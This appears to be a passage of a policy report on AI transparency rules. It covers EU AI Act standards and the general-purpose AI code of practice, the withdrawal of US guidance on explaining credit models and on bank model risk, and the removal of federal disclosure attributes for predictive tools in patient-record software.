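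That criticism is fair to the definition but not to the whole document, which SC 42 wrote as a shared vocabulary and a basis for stricter standards. Its main part sorts information into four levels: the context of a system, the system itself, its models and its datasets. The headings include functional limitations, precluded uses, comparison with alternative systems, and the sources and biases of data. An employer could turn these headings into questions for a vendor, and would at least know what information was missing if the vendor refused to answer some of them.

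The employer would first have to buy ISO/IEC 12792, which ISO lists at 181 Swiss francs. That is trivial for a software company, but a rejected job applicant who wanted to know what she might reasonably ask for is unlikely to pay it.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), the draft that ISO and IEC put to a vote in April 2024, lacks the heading "Constraints on transparency disclosures" that appears in the final version. The editors may simply have given a heading to existing material, since the next passage, on the concept of transparency, begins on page 6 in both versions. The new heading is therefore not clear evidence of a late concession to companies, which usually welcome such constraints. The editors also added headings on transparency objectives and environmental disclosures, which companies had less reason to want.

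Following ISO/IEC 12792 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because a European standard is not automatically a harmonised one. JTC 21 still has to specify which items a developer must provide, to whom and in how much detail. Its experience with quality management suggests this won't be simple.

According to one expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard on how organisations should manage AI. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard for SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject. The ISO text used "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the ISO meaning, the expert said, a company could have weighed people's rights against its own profit.

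JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission later ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting the Act's quality-management requirement. The companies had written the starting text and held the editor's post, but they still lost on the definition, partly because a public official could compare the text with a statute. That comparison will be harder for transparency, because "sufficiently transparent" is much less specific than "risk to health, safety and fundamental rights".

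### Why the standards were late

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. When it reviewed all the drafts that February, it found problems with the level of detail in the requirements and with how the standards fitted together. In October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work. Slides presented to the Council of the EU in 2025 projected the first standards for the second half of 2026, around or after the date when the high-risk rules were due to apply. By February 2026 the Commission had cited no standards for the Act, and legislators then postponed the high-risk rules.

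According to the slides, the delay was due to the technical difficulty, the time needed to reach consensus and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. The last reason is awkward for reformers, because admitting more newcomers from civil society will probably slow a committee down too.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were deliberately delaying to keep the work at ISO. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 did hold up work on quality management for more than a year. But no document shows a plan to delay, and a company that sincerely preferred one worldwide standard would have behaved the same way. Companies benefited from the delay regardless of intent, because it helped justify the postponement.

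### The code for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice takes the place of a standard. The Commission appointed independent chairs to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

The Commission published the drafts, which made the process more open than JTC 21's in one important respect. It received 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. But developers also had workshops with the chairs that other groups did not attend, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. These workshops gave developers a chance to answer everyone else's objections in private.

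The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out in November 2024. The final code followed in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs had gathered the documentation duties into one Model Documentation Form, which the final code keeps. A developer fills in the model's size, design and release date, how it obtained and filtered its training data, and how much computing power and energy it used. The form shows who may receive each item.

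| Recipient | What the developer provides | When |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's AI Office and national authorities | Items marked for them | On request |
| Companies building on the model | Items marked for them, and further information if they need it | While the model is available to them, with 14 days as the normal limit for further requests |
| The public | The summary of training content that the Act requires | When the model goes on sale |

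The code only encourages developers to consider publishing the rest of the form, so a researcher can compare the energy use of two models only if both developers volunteer the data. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Anjinho closed an inquiry on the subject in October by encouraging the Commission to meet those objectives.

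The form is convenient for developers, who already hold nearly all the information it requires. It also helps the AI Office oversee them, because officials can compare models more easily when every developer answers the same questions. Under the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023, each developer could have chosen its own headings.

Birhane and colleagues cite a report that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. That criticism mainly concerns the risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, rather than the documentation form. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found that the Act contains relatively little on malicious use, while the code requires extensive measures to prevent it and to protect models from theft or attack. They also worry that the discretion the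 Act leaves to developers could weaken the limits on AI agents.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral signed the whole code, though Google warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back European AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

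Meta refused to sign the code of practice, but it still owes regulators documentation under Article 53 and has to show in some other way that this documentation is adequate. Signing makes that easier, so the code can become the normal reading of the Act even for companies that reject it. A regulator who receives Meta's documents will naturally look for the items on the form that signatories use.

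### How finely to name the training data

The public summary of training content must be "sufficiently detailed", and the Commission issued a template for it in July 2025, two weeks after the code. The code is voluntary, but developers must use the template rather than their own format.

Under the European Commission's template for summarizing training data, developers must report the types of data they used and their approximate size, in very broad ranges. The top range for text is anything above 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Developers must name the largest public datasets they used and describe in general terms the data they licensed, generated with other models or collected from their own users. Large developers must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies must list the top 5% or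 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

A large developer that scraped two million domains would name 200,000 of them. Those 200,000 would probably account for most of the text, because a few big sites hold much of the web's content. A newspaper is therefore likely to find its domain on the list, but a photographer with a small website probably won't. A novelist whose book someone copied to a large file-sharing site would see the site's address but not the book's title.

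Authors and publishers wanted enough detail to enforce their copyright, and many of their European associations rejected the result as inadequate. Developers wanted to protect trade secrets. The proportions in which a company mixes its sources may well be valuable to a competitor, but a list of websites that any crawler can reach is much less valuable.

The full list of domains would be too long for most people to read, so a developer could offer a search box where a photographer types her own domain and learns whether it is on the list. This would tell her more than the template does and reveal little to a competitor who did not already know which domains to check. The template's 10% rule makes more sense as a limit on a printed list than on what a rights holder can find out.

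### Marking AI-generated content

The labelling duties in Article 50 of the Act led to a third kind of document. In late 2025 the Commission asked for views on guidelines and a code of practice for this article, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported to followers of JTC 21. In the first draft of the code, published that December, the drafters asked developers to combine information in a file's metadata with an invisible watermark, and to offer a free way to check for the marks. *New transparency rules come into force for AI-generated content* (Hodge, 2026) reported that the labelling rules started to apply in August 2026, with a short extension for systems already on the market.

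Compliance with a marking duty is much easier to check than compliance with a duty to provide relevant information. Without access to the model or help from a regulator, a journalist can generate an image with a company's tool and test it for a mark with the company's detector. She can repeat the test after cropping the image or taking a screenshot of it. A screenshot removes the metadata but may leave the watermark.

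She learns less from the test about pictures she finds online. An image without a mark may come from a camera or from a model whose developer ignores the rule, or someone may have removed its mark.

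## Changes in US guidance for lenders and banks, 2022 to 2026

US agencies withdrew much of their detailed guidance on explaining credit models while European committees were still negotiating what "sufficiently transparent" requires. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published circulars in 2022 and 2023 about the reasons that lenders with complex models must give refused applicants, then withdrew both in May 2025. In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with a text that banks can disregard without supervisory criticism. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires lenders to give specific reasons, but they now have less official advice on how to do so.

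### Two circulars on complex models

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB stated that a lender must explain why it refused an applicant even if it does not understand how its neural network or other algorithm reached the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires specific reasons, and Regulation B requires them to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered. Neither makes an exception for complicated technology, so a lender may not use an algorithm that leaves it unable to give accurate reasons.

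Under the CFPB's guidance, a lender has to give up a model for credit decisions if it cannot explain it. The US Chamber of Commerce objected to roughly the same effect in Colorado's draft rules four years later. The CFPB did not ban any particular kind of model, but left lenders to work out whether they could explain theirs.

Most lenders would try to do that with tools that explain a model's decisions after the fact. The CFPB addressed these tools in one endnote, where it wrote that they only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". It did not set a test, and NIST had described several the year before without choosing one.

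Regulation B gives lenders a checklist of sample reasons for adverse credit decisions, but they may not tick the closest reason if it is not the real one. In 2023 the CFPB applied this existing rule to lenders whose models use information from outside the credit file.

- If a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, even if the lender regards the profession as a guide to future earnings.
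- If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods he bought. The Federal Trade Commission had accused the card company CompuCredit in 2008 of limiting credit in this way, over spending at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

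The precise reason is much more useful to the applicant. A nurse told that her projected income is too low might send in more payslips, which would not help her. If she learns that the model used her profession, she can ask whether it penalises a job done mostly by women. The CFPB also pointed out that lenders need not explain how or why a factor mattered, so it is more important that they name the right one.

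The circulars drew their force from the regulation they interpreted and created no duties of their own. The bureau called them general statements of policy and addressed them to the other bodies that enforce consumer finance law, such as state attorneys general and bank regulators.

### What the withdrawal changed

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars among them. It also withdrew its opinion that the duty to give reasons covers changes to existing accounts, and a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring.

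According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the CFPB did not want anyone to enforce the documents while it reviewed its guidance, and the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center notes in its catalogue entry *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the CFPB did not question the content of any of the 67. It withdrew them mainly because its new policy was not to issue guidance. Lenders may have been pleased, but the withdrawal of so many documents at once is poor evidence that anyone lobbied against these two.

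The withdrawal of the CFPB's guidance did not change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, which still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. A lender would have a weak case today if it argued that its model was too complex to explain, because the CFPB had based its guidance almost entirely on those texts.

The loss of the endnote on after-the-fact explanations matters more. Regulation B requires accurate reasons but does not mention explanation tools, so lenders can now more easily argue that using a reasonable tool is enough, without proving that it matches the model. Courts, state attorneys general and bank regulators can still disagree.

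### A refusal that needs two causes

Even a lender that wants to comply can have trouble deciding why it refused an applicant. In a made-up example, a model estimates a 5% risk of default for everyone except people who both use most of their credit card limits and have been in their job for less than a year, whose estimated risk is 25%. The lender refuses anyone above 10%. It therefore refuses an applicant who meets both conditions, though either one alone would have left the estimate at 5%.

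To find the reason, an explanation tool compares her with someone the model would approve and divides the 20-point difference in risk across the facts on which the two differ.

| She is compared with someone who has | Points due to her card balances | Points due to her new job |
|---|---|---|
| High balances and a long-held job | 0 | 20 |
| Low balances and a new job | 20 | 0 |
| Low balances and a long-held job | 10 | 10 |

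The last row uses Shapley values. The tool starts with the low-risk person and changes one fact at a time to match the applicant. Changing either the balances or the job first leaves the risk at 5%, and changing the other then adds all 20 points. The tool averages the two orders, which gives each fact 10 points.

A lender would normally compare her with a group of approved customers. If 60 out of 100 have neither problem, 30 have only high balances and 10 have only a new job, her new job accounts for an average of 12 points (60 comparisons at 10 points and 30 at 20, divided by 100) and her balances for 8. At another lender with the same model, 10 of the 100 approved customers have only high balances and 30 have only a new job, so her balances account for 12 points and her job for 8. The main reason for refusing her therefore differs between the two lenders, even though her application and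 the model are the same.

In the earlier scorecard example, the lender's choice of comparison group also changed the order of the reasons. But on a scorecard, a new job lowers the score by the same number of points whatever else is in the file. Here it lowers the score by either 0 or 20 points, depending on the card balances, so its effect has no fixed size for the lender to report.

If an examiner changes either the job or the balances in her file and runs the model again, it approves her, so both were true reasons. This test would expose a false reason, such as her income, but it does not help the examiner choose between two true ones.

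With only two factors, the lender can list both. The applicant would then probably think she had to fix both, when fixing either would be enough, and Regulation B does not require the lender to correct that impression. In a model with hundreds of inputs and many such combinations, the lender's choice of comparison group would partly determine which four factors the letter lists. If the card debt belongs to someone else and the letter mentions only her job, she might wait a year instead of correcting the error.

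A better letter would tell the applicant that the lender would have approved her with lower balances or a year in her job. The EU's Court of Justice suggested a similar statement for credit profiles, explaining what would have changed the result. US lenders may add such a sentence, but the CFPB never asked for one, and neither circular mentioned comparison groups.

### The 2026 guidance on model risk

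Examiners are better placed than applicants to ask which comparison group a bank uses, because they can request its records. From 2011, the guidance known as SR 11-7 set out what those records should contain. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2.

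| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Complex methods only, excluding simple arithmetic, most fixed rules, and generative and agentic AI |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works | "Adequate" |
| Conceptual soundness | Evidence for the method and the variables, and comparison with alternatives | For some models, "interpretability measures" or benchmarking may be more practical than reviewing the theory |
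| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| If a bank does not follow it | Examiners treated it almost as law | No supervisory criticism, but action remains possible for violations of law and unsafe practices |

The agencies expect the new text to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They still recommend effective challenge by independent experts and still expect banks to compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes.

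The agencies cut the documentation standard the most. The new paragraph on documentation is two sentences long, and its examples are continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and fixing faulty models. Elsewhere the agencies still expect validators to document a model's design and key choices, so a careful bank would record its comparison group anyway. But banks no longer have to meet a documentation standard that examiners can check their files against.

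### Interpretability measures in place of theory

The change to conceptual soundness is easier to defend. If a bank had to supply a theory for every pattern a machine-learning model finds, it might invent one afterwards, so measuring what the model does is more honest.

The agencies do not define "interpretability measures". Banks will probably count Shapley values and similar tools, although these explain a model's output after the fact and do not make the model itself easier to follow. The agencies also do not require banks to check these tools against the model, a requirement the CFPB had set in its endnote.

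An explanation tool also cannot fully replace a theoretical review. It may show that a model relies heavily on the type of phone an applicant used, but a person still has to decide whether this is a sound reason to refuse a loan. Benchmarking, which compares one model's results with another's, has a similar limit, because two models trained on the same flawed data can agree and both be wrong.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had made a supervisors' case for this kind of compromise in September 2025, in a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives their own views. They found that many existing rules on model risk do not mention explainability but imply it through requirements on documentation, validation and independent review, which would be hard to meet with complex AI models. They suggested that regulators may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided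 banks manage the risks.

Their safeguards are more concrete than those in the US text. For example, where a bank uses AI to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses, regulators could limit the models to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the calculated amount. A minimum works there because the danger is that the bank will hold too little capital. It cannot protect a borrower who is refused credit and given a wrong reason, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not let a lender substitute better predictions for accurate reasons.

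SR 26-2 is also poorly suited to protecting a refused applicant because it defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, and a bank that wrongly refuses a good customer loses only a little interest. Banks may put less effort into models they consider immaterial, based on the model's purpose and the size of the business it affects. However, the agencies generally treat models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier, and a tool that picks the reasons for refusal letters arguably belongs in that group.

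### Enforcement after April 2026

The agencies state that the guidance is not enforceable. Davis Polk describes this as a deliberate departure from their earlier approach, in which examiners long treated the 2011 text as if it had the force of law. The agencies can still act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

A regulator can still act on false reasons in a refusal letter, because they violate Regulation B. Previously, an examiner could also criticise a bank for records that did not explain its model, and might discover false reasons in the process. Now the examiner must show a violation or an unsafe practice before criticising the records, and the evidence for that is often in the records themselves.

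The agencies have since also worked on defining an unsafe practice. On 27 August the OCC (2026) announced that it and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had issued a final rule on unsafe practices and on formal demands that banks fix problems. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

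The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that carries the new guidance, also rescinds three other documents: the 2021 handbook booklet that had defined explainability by how well bank staff understand a system; 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, with an appendix on compliance; and a 2021 statement on the models banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law.

### What the banks had asked for

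Banks worried in 2021 that the agencies' joint questions about AI would lead to new rules on models that are hard to explain, according to *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, a Risk.net article. By 2026 the agencies had removed rules instead, and bank associations had asked for much of what the agencies did.

The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), in a letter to the White House that October, made these requests among others:

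- that the agencies clarify that not all AI counts as a "model", partly because it is unclear whether text from a generative system is a "quantitative estimate";
- that the lowest-risk models should not need an independent review before use;
- that banks could adjust every part of their model controls to the actual level of risk;
- that examiners concentrate on harmful outcomes and not on whether a bank has copied each detail of a control framework.

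In its letter to the same office, the Bank Policy Institute said the agencies should narrow the 2011 framework and focus on outcomes rather than procedural checklists, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

The 2026 text, issued within six months, moved towards the banks' position on all of these points, and the agencies wrote that it reflects "supervisory experience and industry feedback" since 2011. This is good evidence that banks as a group influenced the guidance, but not that the October letters did. The Consumer Bankers Association quoted two officials who had spoken before it wrote: the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, who had called for a "cultural change" among examiners, and the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman, who wanted regulators to be less cautious. The letters may mostly have added detail to a change that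 officials already wanted.

The industry was also divided. *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'*, another Risk.net article, reports that senior model risk executives at US banks opposed the institute's call for repeal and wanted consistent supervision. Their position makes sense, because a risk officer who tells a lending manager to rework a profitable model has more authority if an examiner may ask about it later. The Consumer Bankers Association thought the 2011 guidance had "the right foundational building blocks" and asked for clarification. The agencies went further than clarification, and their final position was closer to the institute's.

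Banks did not get everything they wanted. The American Bankers Association wanted the public to be able to comment on new guidance, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), but the OCC's account of how the text came about mentions no public draft. A public draft would have given consumer groups a chance to object to the shorter documentation standard.

Banks also wanted more transparency from AI vendors, and the agencies did little about it. A bank that buys an AI model often cannot get the test results and data descriptions that regulators expect it to have, and a small bank has little power over a large vendor. The Consumer Bankers Association asked the agencies to explore requiring vendors to disclose more, and to use their existing power to examine vendors that refuse. In the 2026 text, the agencies acknowledge that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, but still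 advise them to understand the model. Granting the association's request would have helped loan applicants too, since a bank cannot give accurate reasons for a score that its vendor will not explain.

### The industry's own definition

In February 2026, Treasury began announcing AI documents for the financial sector, including a lexicon that officials and industry representatives had prepared together. A shared vocabulary would be useful because financial authorities have no agreed definition of explainability. Wolf & Company, a consultancy that advises banks, counts six publications from this work in its article *AI Explainability*.

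Wolf & Company most recommends a paper on explainability, which it attributes to the Bank Policy Institute and the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with government on the sector's security. According to the firm's summary, the paper distinguishes *interpretability*, a technical understanding of how a model works, from *explainability*, a "business-relevant justification of outputs".

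The definition of interpretability is close to the usual one, but the word "justification" creates a problem because a justification can make a refusal look sensible without being what caused it. In the CFPB's example, low projected income could justify refusing an applicant whose profession counted against her, but the bureau said that giving it as the reason would probably be unlawful. A bank that trained its staff on this definition and applied it to refusal letters could violate Regulation B while following the industry's best advice. The paper may guard against this in its details, and Wolf & Company's wording may be looser than the original.

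The rest of the approach has five parts: governance, data, controls on what users can ask a system to do, testing, and monitoring. It includes explanations adapted to regulators, internal teams and clients, and recommends "data nutrition labels", short descriptions of a dataset's contents and possible biases. Crosman (2026), in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?*, reported in September that the idea was starting to take off. Such a label could show an examiner that a lender had bought shopping data, but it would not show an applicant whether that data counted against her.

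Neither the lexicon nor the paper binds banks. But Wolf & Company calls the paper "guidance" and a roadmap for a "new regulatory landscape", and gives banks a 90-day plan for implementing it. Edelman found that personnel managers and lawyers promoted their own procedures as requirements of the civil rights laws, and consultants could promote this paper the same way. It is too early to know whether examiners will accept the paper as the standard. They have less to compare it with now that the official documentation standard is gone.

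### Generative AI without a standard

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to rely on their own risk management. Agentic systems carry out tasks themselves, such as moving money, with limited supervision. SR 26-2 still covers ordinary machine-learning models, so the models that are hardest to explain have the least guidance. If a bank used a language model to read applicants' bank statements and recommend refusals, SR 26-2 would not apply to the model, but the Act would still require the bank to give accurate reasons for each refusal.

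The exclusion was supposed to be temporary. In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by early December. Banks and consumer groups therefore had no joint federal process for debating what explainability should mean for these systems.

By June 2026, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations (PYMNTS, 2026, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that regulators were increasing their scrutiny of AI. In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, gave state examiners questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State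 bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That month, state attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework that its examiners may use for generative and agentic systems. Following a recent executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what the law calls artificial intelligence. Examiners are to look mainly at the consequences of failure, not at how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may therefore deserve more attention than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

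The OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. When a bank classifies a system's risk, it "could" consider explainability along with factors such as the sensitivity of the data and whether the bank can reverse a decision. The part on transparency is mostly about the bank's internal reports.

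The OCC reminds examiners that the technology does not change a bank's legal obligations, and that its opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders that they may not use a model if they cannot give accurate reasons for its decisions to refuse credit. The 2026 documents do not include this rule, so an examiner who reads only those would have to work it out from Regulation B.

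## Information about AI in patient-record software, 2023 to 2026

American hospitals get much of their predictive software from the vendors of their electronic patient records. The system that stores a patient's blood results may also estimate her risk of sepsis or of returning to hospital within a month. Since the end of 2024, federal rules have required these vendors to give hospitals 31 facts about each predictive tool, far more than a lender must tell a borrower it refuses. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

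### Certification as a way to require disclosure

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies patient-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for exchanging health data, so most vendors need it. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians. ONC could therefore set disclosure terms for nearly the whole industry without a new law on AI.

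ONC's slides on the new proposal, *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), list the "source attributes" that certified software already had to show for clinical advice: a citation, the developer, the source of funding and the date of release or revision. These suit a drug-interaction alert, because a doctor can look up the cited study, but a model that has learned patterns from thousands of patient records has no such study behind each warning.

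In April 2023 ONC proposed a much longer list of information for predictive tools, as part of the HTI-1 rule. ONC (2024) published the final version in January 2024, and vendors had to comply from 31 December that year. HHS wanted clinical users to have a consistent set of basic information to judge whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

### The 31 attributes

The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) gives the nine categories into which the rule sorts the attributes.

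| Category | What the vendor states |
|---|---|
| Details of the tool | Who developed it, who paid for it, and what it produces, such as a risk score |
| Purpose | Intended use, patients and users, and the part it should play in a decision |
| Cautioned uses | Known risks and limits, and settings or patients it does not suit |
| Development and inputs | Whom the training data included and left out, and whether the model uses facts such as race, sex or age |
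| Fairness process | How the developer tried to reduce bias |
| External validation | Who tested the tool on data from elsewhere, and on which patients |
| Performance | Measures of validity and fairness, in the developer's own data and in outside data |
| Maintenance | How the developer monitors validity and fairness after release |
| Updates | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

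ONC set no minimum for any of these. A vendor could certify a tool that performed badly, as long as it disclosed the performance. For some items, including external validation, it could also state that the information was not available. That statement is useful to a hospital, which learns that nobody may have tested the tool outside the developer's own data.

Vendors also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied, and the public could read a summary of how they did so. The software only had to show the attributes to a limited set of identified users, who could be a hospital's informatics staff. The rule gave patients no right to see them, and a researcher who wanted to compare two vendors' sepsis tools would have needed help from the vendors' customers.

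### What a hospital could work out from the list

As an invented example, suppose a vendor tested its sepsis alert in intensive care units where 20% of patients had sepsis. The alert went off for 80% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. A hospital wants to use it on general wards, where 4% of patients have sepsis.

| Per 1,000 patients | Vendor's test units | Hospital's general wards |
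|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 40 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 32 |
| False alerts | 80 | 96 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 67% | 25% |

On the wards, nurses would see three false alerts for every correct one, although the tool itself is no worse. To predict this, the hospital needs only its own sepsis rate and three facts from the vendor, which are the two performance figures and the kind of patients in the test. This is where the list is most clearly useful for oversight, because a hospital without data scientists can do this calculation before it buys the tool.

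The calculation assumes the alert would still catch 80% of cases on the new wards, which may be wrong. In a 2021 study, University of Michigan researchers tested the sepsis model of Epic, the largest vendor of American hospital records, on their own hospital's patients. The model missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Epic's own figures had suggested that it performed considerably better. A vendor's label can help a hospital spot a mismatch, but it cannot replace testing the model on the hospital's own patients.

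### Tools made by other companies

ONC's 2023 proposal covered predictive tools that a vendor's software merely enabled or connected to, including other companies' tools. The final rule covered only tools the vendor supplied as part of its certified software. ONC also dropped a lighter requirement for the software to indicate when source attributes from other parties were unavailable. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* quotes the agency as having "not finalized" this requirement.

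A hospital that used its record vendor's sepsis tool would receive all 31 attributes, but it might receive none if it bought a start-up's tool and connected it to the same records. Staff could enter the start-up's information into the software themselves, but they had to obtain it first.

The narrower scope makes sense because a record vendor doesn't know how a start-up chose its training data, and a duty to report it would have produced guesses or empty fields. Landlords in Colorado's draft rules have the same problem with their screening software. But this reason doesn't apply to the lighter duty, because a vendor can tell when a field is empty, and a line saying so would have prompted a hospital to ask.

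Healthcare IT News reported that developers had long worried about the workload and tight deadlines. The change in scope eased both, so vendors probably had some influence on it. A general complaint is weak evidence that they had more, particularly when the agency had its own practical reasons to scale back.

### The Coalition for Health AI's model card

The Coalition for Health AI is a private association whose members include hospital systems such as Mayo Clinic and Duke Health and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. It publishes a model card that developers fill in for each tool. The card has fields for the developer, source of funding, intended use and patients, unsuitable settings, known risks, data used to develop the tool, steps taken against bias, and maintenance. It also has fields for results on usefulness, fairness and safety, with a description of the data behind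 each test.

These fields follow the federal list closely, so a vendor could reuse much of the work from one document in the other. The card also includes some details that matter more for newer products, such as which foundation model a tool uses. Its main weakness is that developers complete it voluntarily and write the answers themselves.

The coalition includes both buyers and sellers of medical AI. That makes its card more credible than a form written by vendors alone, but large hospital systems, some of which develop their own tools, can take part more easily than small ones. When the federal list ends, the card may become the standard that hospitals ask for. A private body would then define adequate information, and its members include the companies that have to supply it.

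### HTI-5

On 29 December 2025, almost exactly a year after vendors had to start complying, HHS published a proposal to remove the list as part of a larger deregulatory rule known as HTI-5 (HHS, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025). ONC wanted to abolish 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. According to ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, one revision would "fully remove" the AI "model card" requirements.

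ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith's note *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Commenters could in principle have answered the first reason with evidence, but they had little chance of changing White House policy.

In a February letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label. The American College of Physicians (2026) warned that without safeguards the changes in HTI-5 as a whole could shift liability to physicians and add to the burdens on small, independent and rural practices. The loss of the attributes fits the warning about liability, because a doctor may be held responsible for following a bad prediction after her hospital has lost its right to know how the vendor tested the tool.

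In the final rule, published on 26 October 2026, ONC scaled back its plans, removing 14 criteria instead of 34 and postponing its changes to the rules against blocking the exchange of health information. It still removed all 31 attributes, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. A large majority of those who commented on the attributes had opposed this, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on AI in medicine. An agency may reject the majority's view if its reasons are good enough. But ONC was evidently able to change other parts of its proposal, so keeping this part was a choice.

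The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software vendors, was pleased that ONC had adopted "a number of recommendations" it and others had made before and during the rulemaking. ONC likewise writes in the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that it received suggestions through "informal engagements" as well as formal comments. This is good evidence that vendors influenced HTI-5 as a whole, but poor evidence about the attributes, which the association's statement does not mention. The association also welcomed ONC's decisions to drop some of its original proposals, so vendors did not simply want as little regulation as possible. As with the FDA's guidance on clinical software, the government already wanted to deregulate, and two executive orders had told agencies to.

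### Whether anyone used the information

ONC justified the removal partly by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. This is plausible, because a nurse responding to a sepsis alert has no time to read how the developer chose the training data, and that information would not tell her whether the patient has sepsis.

According to Nonalgorithmic, some of the commenters replied that the real readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. The requirement's original purpose supports this view. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes that purpose as helping healthcare providers understand a tool's capabilities and limitations before they use it. In the example above, one person who reads the list once can stop a tool that would otherwise send thousands of false alerts. A count of how often clinicians open the card would capture at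 most that one reading. A better measure would be how often hospitals rejected, restricted or adjusted a tool because of what the vendor disclosed.

ONC's argument would be stronger if the committees had ignored the attributes too. But the committees had little time to start using them, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year when HHS proposed to end it. A hospital that chose its sepsis tool in 2022 would not have had to decide on it again until the contract came up for renewal.

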